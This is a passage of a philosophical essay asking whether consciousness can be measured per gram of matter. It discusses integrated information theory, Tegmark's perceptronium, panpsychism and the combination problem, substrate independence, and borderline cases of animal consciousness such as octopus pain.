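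In version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues answer the first problem with a new way of measuring differences, which they say is the only one consistent with IIT's requirements. Those who accept the requirements can therefore set the problem aside.

The second problem is that the formula treats all possible states of a system as equally likely to begin with. This works for a switch with two positions, but not for the voltage across a neuron's membrane. That voltage can vary continuously and has no exact upper or lower limit, and one can't spread probability evenly over an unlimited range.

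Third, the formula applies only to systems without memory, in which the present state alone determines the chances of what happens next. Suppose we record only whether a drifting quantity is above or below some line. If it crossed the line a moment ago, it may well cross back, but if it has been above the line for hours, it is probably too far up to return soon. So we can't calculate the chances just from knowing that it is above the line now. Recordings of brain activity have this kind of memory.

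Tegmark points out that describing the system more fully, for example by recording the quantity's exact value, can often remove the memory. But IIT requires comparing every possible way of dividing a system into units, states and time steps, and using whichever gives the highest value. If even one of those descriptions has memory, the comparison can't be completed.

Barrett and colleagues say that the second and third problems remain in version 4.0, so the formula gives no answer for a brain. They also say that nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system. According to Mayeux, the usual software can handle only about a dozen units, even for idealised networks. A network of 100 units can be cut in two in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, and the current theory also considers cuts into more than two parts.

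Experiments inspired by IIT therefore measure something other than Φ. In the most successful ones, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response from the scalp. The response is complex and widespread in people who are awake, and simpler and more local in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Doctors have used an index of this complexity to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues call the index a proxy for Φ, not an approximation to it. The index may tell us something about Φ, as a country's economic output tells us something about how well people live there, but no formula connects the two or limits how far apart they can be. Rival theories can also explain the results of these experiments.

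The most prominent tests of IIT don't settle the question either. Supporters of IIT and of its main rival, which SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023) summarises as "brain wide information sharing", agreed in advance on predictions that would tell their theories apart. The results, published in 2025, went against some of each side's predictions. IIT's supporters had wrongly predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. The predictions were about where and when brain activity would occur, and nobody measured Φ, so the tests can't show whether Φ is the amount of experience.

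### Consciousness as a state of matter

Tegmark starts from the way physicists classify substances. They call a substance solid if its viscosity is practically infinite and fluid otherwise. A fluid is a liquid if it is hard to compress and its molecules spread slowly, and if not, its electrical conductivity shows whether it is a gas or a plasma. Tegmark suggests that conscious matter, which he names "perceptronium", might be another state that a few such measurements could pick out. He proposes four conditions:

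1. Information: it can store a lot of information.
2. Dynamics: it can process a lot of information.
3. Independence: forces inside it affect it much more than forces from outside.
4. Integration: it doesn't consist of nearly independent parts.

(He adds that evolved creatures will mostly record information that is useful to them, but he doesn't think consciousness requires this.)

A gold ring can store information, since a name engraved on it lasts for years, while one traced on a pond disappears within a second. But a ring doesn't process anything. A diesel engine runs largely by itself but stores very little. A hard drive stores a great deal, but its bits are independent of each other. According to Tegmark's short 2014 New Scientist version of *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, just as being hard to compress is necessary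 but not sufficient for being a liquid.

His measure of integration is also called Φ and also uses the least damaging cut. But it measures how much one can learn about one part of a system by looking at the other, rather than how much the parts affect each other. If two switches are always in the same position, and are equally likely to be on or off, we can learn the position of one by looking at the other, and Φ is 1 bit. If the switches are independent, Φ is 0.

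Tegmark applies this to a square sheet of 2,500 tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. When the sheet is very hot, the magnets point up or down at random and Φ is 0. When it is very cold, they all point the same way, so you can work out the direction of all the others from any one of them, but that is only 1 bit of information. In between, the magnets form patches, and Φ grows as the square root of the number of magnets. Like Aguilera and Di Paolo, Tegmark finds the most integration near a transition between order and disorder. He compares the cold sheet to a brain during an epileptic seizure, when vast numbers of neurons fire together and can't carry separate information.

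### Thirty-seven bits

Tegmark then estimates Φ for a network the size of a brain. He uses a standard model of memory, the Hopfield network, which settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns. Someone who remembers a whole song after hearing a slightly wrong line of it is doing something similar. A network of n neurons can store at most about 0.14n patterns. Its state then shows only which of these it has settled into, so the number of bits is the number of times one can halve the list of patterns before a single one is left:

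Φ ≤ log₂(0.14n)

For 10¹¹ neurons, Tegmark ignores the factor of 0.14 and gets about 37 bits, enough for a few words of text. Keeping the factor gives 34 bits.

Because of the logarithm, a network with twice as many neurons has only one more bit. By Tegmark's rougher formula, a gram of cortex and its wiring, with 13 million neurons, could have up to 24 bits, while all 1,200 grams, with 16 billion neurons, could have only up to 34. On this estimate, a figure measured for one gram would be almost useless for predicting the figure for the whole.

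Other ways of storing information would integrate much more of it. If the stable patterns were chosen at random, and there were enough of them, n neurons could have about n/2 bits of integrated information, or 50 billion bits for a brain. But the number of bits needed to list the patterns would be more than ten billion digits long, far more bits than all the particles in the universe could store.

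People seem to experience much more than 37 bits at once. Tegmark considers three explanations: the brain may store information in some cleverer way, we may be aware of much less than we think, or this Φ may be the wrong measure. On the second, he cites estimates that about ten million bits a second reach the brain from the senses and that we are aware of only 10 to 50 of them.

He favours the third because quantum mechanics allows many more ways of cutting a system in two, so the least damaging cut does even less damage. By this measure, larger systems can be less integrated than smaller ones, with the maximum falling from about 0.25 bits for two quantum bits to 0.04 for 20. Rather than conclude that people have a quarter of a bit of experience, Tegmark suggests that the processing of information has to be integrated, not just its storage. He doesn't have a finished measure of that.

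Tegmark says in a footnote that his Φ can grow with the size of a system, whereas Tononi's is more like an average per bit. That description fits the scores Tononi used to choose a cut better than it fits the Φ that Aaronson calculated, which can also grow. Neither measure is extensive, because two separate sheets of magnets carry no information about each other and so together have a Φ of zero by both measures.

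### What the measures would explain

Low viscosity and resistance to compression are most of what it means to be a liquid, so explaining why a substance flows easily and keeps its volume under pressure largely explains why it is liquid.

Tegmark's conditions could explain some things about a brain in the same way. Integration explains how a network can recover a whole memory from a fragment, and why damage to a few neurons needn't destroy it. Independence explains why a brain can keep working with the eyes shut. But Tegmark doesn't try to derive experience from these conditions. He takes it as a "hard fact" that some arrangements of particles are conscious and others aren't, and looks for physical differences between the two, which he calls "physical correlates of consciousness". If he found them, a doctor might be able to tell whether an unresponsive patient was in pain without knowing why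 the patient's brain state hurts.

Albantakis and colleagues, who support IIT, say that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects the theory describes, not just correlated with it, and that this structure should account for every property of the experience. They have made some progress on particular properties. For example, the overlaps between neighbouring groups of units in a grid form the same pattern as the overlaps between regions of the visual field, which might explain why space looks extended.

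That would explain the layout of an experience, but the identity is an assumption. Aaronson says he can imagine zombies with a trillion times our Φ, and nothing in the definition of Φ rules them out. A materialist can answer, as Papineau does about pain, that an identity needs no further explanation. But physicists could derive argon's viscosity from the collisions of its atoms, so they didn't have to assume that the collisions produce it.

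## Whether consciousness is a property of matter at all

Before anyone can say how much consciousness there is in a gram, they have to decide whether experience belongs to material, as heat does, or only to something the material makes up. Joules per gram is a meaningful measure of the heat absorbed by ice partly because the ice itself takes up the heat. Votes per gram would be of little use because a vote belongs to a whole person.

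### A little mind in every particle

Consciousness per gram fits best with the view that every particle has a little of what minds are made of. The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford defended this view in an 1878 essay. In its closing pages, translated into Portuguese as *Pamprotopsiquismo*, he calls the ingredient "mind-stuff". He says that a moving molecule has no mind or consciousness, but it has a small piece of mind-stuff. In his account, these pieces combine into the faint beginnings of feeling when molecules form the film on the underside of a jellyfish, and into a human consciousness when they form a human brain.

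Clifford argued that an unbroken line of ancestors, each only slightly different from the next, connects us to lifeless matter. He saw no reason to think that anything as simple as a sea squirt is conscious, but he also found no place in the line where consciousness could suddenly have begun. He concluded that every motion of matter comes with some event that could be part of a mind. James, in *The Principles of Psychology*, supports this step by citing a girl in a novel who excuses her illegitimate baby by saying that it was a very small one. His point is that even a tiny amount of consciousness would be entirely new in a world that had none.

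A reviewer in The Spectator complained in January 1878 that Clifford believed wonderful things on "less than no evidence at all". The reviewer had a point, because an unbroken line of descent also connects horses to legless ancestors, and nobody infers that those ancestors had legs to some small degree. Clifford also needs the claim that feeling, unlike a leg, can't come from rearranging things that have none. Strawson's argument about liquids is meant to show this.

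If Clifford was right, a gram of matter contains some amount of mind-stuff, though he gave no way to measure it. There would still be no fixed amount of consciousness per gram, because he thought consciousness depends on how the pieces of mind-stuff are put together. A gram of granite might have as much mind-stuff as a gram of brain but no consciousness.

Many panpsychists today go further than Clifford and say that particles have experiences. In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of, and he thinks matter is made of consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that this is the simplest guess because the matter in brains is the only matter whose inner nature we know anything about, and that nature involves experience. He infers that other matter is probably similar. But brains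 are a very unusual sample of matter, so we can't safely generalize from them to the rest.

Suppose, though, that every electron and quark had one tiny experience, all of the same size. We could then find the amount of experience per gram by counting particles. A gram of brain contains about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, with three quarks in each, and a little over half as many electrons, which makes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ tiny experiences. A gram of lead would have only about 4% fewer, so we would learn almost nothing from this figure about what makes brains special.

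### A hundred feelings and twelve words

James saw why mind-stuff appealed to people who believed in evolution, but he argued that it could never add up to a mind. If a hundred feelings were packed together, however closely, each would remain the same feeling and include no awareness of the others. If a feeling that belonged to the whole group then appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the first hundred. He also imagined telling twelve men one word each of a twelve-word sentence. However tightly they crowded together, none of them would be aware of the whole sentence.

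He compares the mistake to one in algebra. Being aware of *a* and being aware of *b* don't amount to being aware of both together, just as 3² + 4² is 25 but (3 + 4)² is 49.

The philosopher Herbert Spencer thought feelings could combine, and took musical tones as an example. We hear taps separately at up to about 16 a second, but faster taps run together into a tone. Spencer thought the tone consisted of a tiny feeling for each tap. James answered that the taps could combine in the nerves, before anyone feels anything. Similarly, slow electric shocks make a frog's muscle twitch once per shock, but fast ones hold it in a single steady contraction.

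He added that if feelings could combine by themselves, cutting the nerve paths between two parts of a brain shouldn't matter, because the feelings could still join across the gap. In fact, such a cut can separate the words a person hears from the rest of their ideas. Goff could reply that electrical signals are themselves something consciousness does, so cutting a nerve changes the mental facts too.

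James's reply to Leibniz is the most relevant to consciousness per gram. Leibniz had argued that to hear the roar of the sea, we must hear each wave a little, since a hundred thousand nothings can't add up to something. James replied that a one-pound weight may tip a balance that a one-ounce weight doesn't move at all, even though each of the sixteen ounces helps to tip it. In the same way, every gram of a brain might help to produce experience even if no gram had any experience of its own.

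James went too far when he treated water in the same way. He thought water was only the old atoms in a new position, and that its new properties were effects on other things, such as our senses. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, notes that few philosophers accept James's general view that wholes exist only for onlookers or through their effects on other things. When honey runs off a table, its layers drag on one another whether or not anyone is watching. But James's point about feelings still holds. If we know how the molecules in honey move and pull on one another, we can work out that it must flow slowly, whereas knowing about a hundred separate feelings doesn't seem to tell us that there must be one more.

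### The combination problem

Philosophers now call this the combination problem, and Chalmers divides it into three problems. The first is how tiny subjects, meaning beings that have experiences, could together make up one large subject. The second is how a few basic qualities could produce every colour, smell and sound. Particles have only a handful of basic properties, such as mass and charge, so they presumably have only a handful of basic qualities. The third is why experience has the structure it does. Someone looking out of a window experiences a landscape, which is arranged differently from the particles in their brain.

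Chalmers turns the problem about subjects into an argument like the one about zombies. We can apparently imagine a brain in which every particle has its own tiny experience but the person has none. Panpsychists who reject materialism because they can conceive of zombies cannot consistently dismiss this argument. Roelofs (2020) describes the challenge as showing that explanations of human consciousness in terms of tiny minds do better than physicalist ones.

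Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, suggests that minds combine when a special relation holds between them. Physicists wouldn't have noticed this relation because they study only what things do, and we wouldn't find it by introspection because each of us can observe only our own mind. So when we imagine the particles without the person, we may be leaving out the bonds between them. The proposal shows how combination could be possible, but it doesn't explain how combination works. A materialist could just as easily say that some unknown relation between neurons produces experience.

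Others deny that particles are subjects. Coleman (2012), in *Mental Chemistry*, tries to solve the problem by giving up some of its assumptions. In other work, he has argued that particles have qualities that nobody experiences until those qualities become part of a mind, so no minds have to merge. Chalmers thinks that starting without tiny subjects may make the problem slightly easier, but one still has to explain how non-subjects could make up a subject.

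Another answer is that a person's mind is something new that appears when smaller minds come together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* mentions Mørch's version, in which the smaller minds fuse and we can partly understand why. This avoids James's picture of a hundred feelings that stay unchanged. But experience per gram is no longer easy to calculate, because the idea of fusion doesn't imply that the experience of merging minds adds up the way the masses of merging raindrops do.

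Chalmers found that none of the proposed solutions had gained much support.

### Patterns and what carries them

Most other theories tie experience to how a brain is organised. If only the organisation matters, experience is substrate independent, as fluid flow largely is.

In his best-known argument for this, Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that receive and send exactly the same signals. She behaves as before and keeps saying that tomatoes look bright red. If chips can't support experience, hers must either vanish at a single replacement or fade along the way. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that one neuron could make so much difference, or that a clear-headed person could see a dull pink and sincerely insist that it was bright red. He concludes that her experience would probably stay the same.

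People with Anton's syndrome are sincerely wrong about what they see, but they have brain damage, whereas this person's reasoning would be as good as ever. The argument is strong if chips could do everything neurons do, which nobody has shown.

If the chips weighed a tenth as much as the neurons, her consciousness per gram would rise tenfold while her experience stayed the same, so the figure would mostly reflect the weight of the chips.

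Some processes can be measured per gram. When coal burns, for example, half a pile gives off half the heat. But if a brain's work could be done by chips, half of those chips sitting in a drawer wouldn't do half the work.

Experience might instead require a particular material, such as living nerve cells. Even then, there might be no fixed amount of experience per gram of that material, just as a violin's sound depends on its wood without each gram of wood adding a set amount of sound.

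Schleisman and Levin (2026), in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, question whether consciousness emerges from complex matter at all. They wrote for AI researchers, who often expect machines to become conscious as they grow more complex. Their evidence is that people differ greatly in the complexity of their brains, senses and behaviour, without any clear matching difference in consciousness. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later wrote eloquently about her experiences. A woman known as EG was born without the left temporal lobe, which is normally important for language, but has learned Russian so well that she has dreamed in it. Amazon warehouse workers follow a scanner's instructions all day, and an alien watching them might never guess how much goes on in their heads.

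Schleisman and Levin suggest that consciousness may be something that uses a brain rather than a product of the brain's complexity. If so, consciousness per gram would not describe a property of brain matter, just as drivers per kilogram would not describe a property of a car's material.

Schleisman and Levin's cases show that experience doesn't require any one sense or a standard brain layout. But they are a poor test of whether it requires complexity, because Keller and EG both had very complex brains. Schleisman and Levin also cite a 44-year-old man with fluid on the brain who supposedly had only about 5% of a brain. In such cases, the fluid presses the brain against the skull, so a scan can exaggerate how much is missing. They also cite evidence that awareness depends on the brainstem, which monitors the state of the body, and they know of no adult who has lived without one. If that is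 right, consciousness may depend on a simpler part of the brain than people thought, but it still depends on matter.

### Whether a brain can be in pain

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that even a whole brain should not be called conscious. In their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, they object to neuroscientists writing that brains see, decide and remember. In their view, only a person or another animal can do these things, and saying that a brain does them is a mistake of language. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

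Bennett and Hacker follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that we can speak of sensations only in living human beings and in things that behave like them. We learn to use the word "pain" in connection with what people do when they are hurt, such as crying out or nursing a limb. A brain can't do any of this, so they consider "the brain is in pain" meaningless rather than false, just as it makes no sense to say that a chess player's liver resigned the game. It would make even less sense to ask how much pain a gram of the brain contains.

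Searle replied that they had confused what pain is with how we find out that somebody is in pain. We rely on winces and cries, but a brain kept alive in a vat could perhaps be in agony without being able to do either. Dennett defended the way neuroscientists talk. He argued that neuroscientists stretch words like "remember" to cover parts of the brain that do a simpler version of the same job, much as programmers do with computers. We have to find out case by case whether this helps to explain anything.

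Both replies seem right. Our everyday words developed long before anyone knew about neurons, so the rules for using them can't settle what has experiences. But neither helps anyone measure consciousness per gram. Searle's example involves a whole, working brain, and Dennett expected smaller parts of the brain to do simpler jobs, not to have smaller shares of a person's pain.

### Four ways for a question to go wrong

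The question "How much does Tuesday weigh?" has no answer, because days aren't the sort of thing that has weight. Philosophers call treating a day as if it could have a weight a category mistake.

The question "How much phlogiston is there in a gram of wood?" has a false presupposition, since there is no phlogiston, but it isn't a category mistake. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that phlogiston was a substance that escaped from things as they burned, and a substance can have an amount per gram.

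One joke may well be funnier than another, but there is no unit of funniness, so we can't say how many times funnier it is.

The word "mountain" is too vague to settle how many mountains there are in Scotland. The usual list of those over 3,000 feet has 282 entries, but that answers the question only if lower hills don't count.

We can make the question about mountains answerable by choosing a definition, and someone might make the one about jokes answerable by inventing a good scale. Neither approach would work for the weight of Tuesday. Chemists had to learn from experiments that phlogiston didn't exist.

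What is wrong with "how much consciousness per gram?" depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

| View | What has the experience | Main problem with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Every particle has some experience | Each particle, and perhaps larger things too | Missing scale |
| Small minds fuse into a larger one | The fused whole | False presupposition that each gram keeps a share |
| Experience is what a brain does, or follows from it by an extra law | A working brain, or a machine that works the same way | False presupposition that each gram does a share |
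| Integrated information theory | The most integrated system | False presupposition that each gram has its own share of Φ |
| Pain is a brain state, though nobody can deduce this | A creature in that state | Missing scale, and perhaps a vague term |
| Bennett and Hacker's view | The whole animal | Category mistake |
| Illusionism | Nothing, if "experience" means an indescribable inner quality | False presupposition that there is such a quality |

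The particle view lacks a scale because nobody knows whether an electron's experience is larger or smaller than a quark's. My calculation for lead assumed they were equal.

On most of these views, asking about consciousness per gram makes sense but wrongly assumes that each gram of a brain has its own share of the experience. That assumption could have been true, as the equivalent one is for heat.

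### Whether "is this conscious?" has an answer

Some writers think that even the simpler question of whether something is conscious often has no answer. In another essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares it to asking whether a rock is a table. People picnicking on a beach might sit around a flat rock and eat from it. They can know everything about the rock and still disagree about whether to call it a table, though only about the word. Tomasik thinks that, in the same way, once we know what is going on inside an insect or a computer program, all that remains is to decide whether to count that as consciousness.

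Tomasik still thinks that claims about consciousness can be right or wrong once we choose a definition. "Justice" is a vague word too, but after defining it we still have to study a society to find out how just it is. Because he cares mainly about ethics, he chooses to define conscious emotions as the physical processes that he cares about morally.

Jacy Reese Anthis defends a similar position, which he calls consciousness semanticism. He argues that definitions such as "something it is like" are too imprecise to sort every possible creature into conscious and unconscious. If so, experiments can't settle every case, because the definitions don't determine what the answer would be.

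A realist about consciousness will reply that there either is something it is like to be an insect or there isn't. Whether to call a rock a table is only a choice of words, but if a damaged insect is in agony, it is in agony whatever we call it. Realists add that they don't need to define "experience", because each of us can attend to a pain and say that we mean this sort of thing. Goff thinks our knowledge that we have experiences is more certain than our knowledge of any empirical fact.

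Tomasik answers that pointing works for electrons because they are all exactly alike. If someone points to one and says "that is what I mean by an electron", we know what else counts. Minds differ, so pointing to one pain doesn't tell us how similar another creature's state has to be to count as pain.

The realist seems right that our own pains are more than a matter of definition. But being certain about our own case doesn't show that every other case is clear-cut. A man over two metres tall can be certain that he is tall, even though no exact height separates tall people from the rest.

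### Creatures on the border

Materialists have a particular reason to expect borderline cases of consciousness. Birch (2022) gives the example of a theory that ties experience to certain cells in one layer of the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain. The layers presumably evolved gradually, so some ancestors of mammals had a cortex that was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. On this theory, it might be neither true nor false that these animals were conscious. Birch calls this a mild form of indeterminacy because few living species, if any, would be borderline cases.

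Many people can't make sense of a borderline case of consciousness, since even the faintest blur is already an experience. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks imagination is an unfair test, because we try to imagine what a borderline experience would be like, and anything we can imagine in that way is clearly an experience. He argues that borderline cases are hard to avoid. Unless only humans are conscious, or everything is, consciousness must begin somewhere among simpler creatures. Their brains differ by small steps, so a sudden jump to consciousness would be surprising.

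The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Goff and the philosopher Michael Tye start from the same small steps but hold that consciousness has no borderline cases. Some tiny change in the arrangement of an animal's particles would then have to have produced consciousness for the first time. They find this so arbitrary that they prefer Clifford's view that something of consciousness was there all along. But being unable to imagine a borderline experience is weak evidence against it, and putting even a trace of consciousness in every electron seems a bigger step than accepting borderline cases.

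Birch is more worried about a radical indeterminacy that could affect most animals. It arises for materialists who, like Papineau, say that experience is physical but that we can't deduce it from physical facts. When we think of our experiences as "this sort of thing", the states we have in mind share at least two properties. They play a certain role in the mind, such as making information available to many parts of it at once, and they involve a certain mechanism of nerve cells, probably one that only mammals have. In people, the role and the mechanism always occur together, but birds, fish and octopuses may have the role without the mechanism. Birch argues that nothing about our concept of experience determines which of the two it refers to, so there may be no fact about whether these animals are conscious.

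He borrows a comparison from Carruthers, in which someone often remarks that a place is "that sort of neighbourhood". Suppose all the places she has said this about are rich and have few guns. We can't tell from her remarks so far whether a rich district abroad with many guns is that sort of neighbourhood. We could take her there and see what she says, but we can't take anyone into the mind of an octopus.

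The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests that a concept refers to whatever makes it useful for predictions. For example, we can predict that people are more likely to remember what they consciously saw. But Birch thinks the role and the mechanism explain this equally well, the role in terms of the mind and the mechanism in terms of neurons. If he is right, there may also be no fact about whether experience is substrate independent. The person whose neurons were replaced by chips would keep the role but lose the mechanism, and nothing would determine whether she was still conscious.

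In a 2021 experiment, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injured spot until a local anaesthetic took effect. They also came to avoid the chamber where they were injured and to prefer the one where they were given the anaesthetic. Many scientists would take this as evidence of pain. If Birch's argument works, there might be no fact about whether the octopuses felt pain, even if we learned everything about their brains and behaviour.

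Birch finds this deeply troubling because he thinks an animal's interests deserve more weight if the animal consciously feels what happens to it. Someone convinced that the injection either hurt or didn't could take his argument as a reason to reject this kind of materialism. Materialists could avoid the problem by defining pain by its role, but they would then have to persuade us that the definition doesn't leave out how pain feels.
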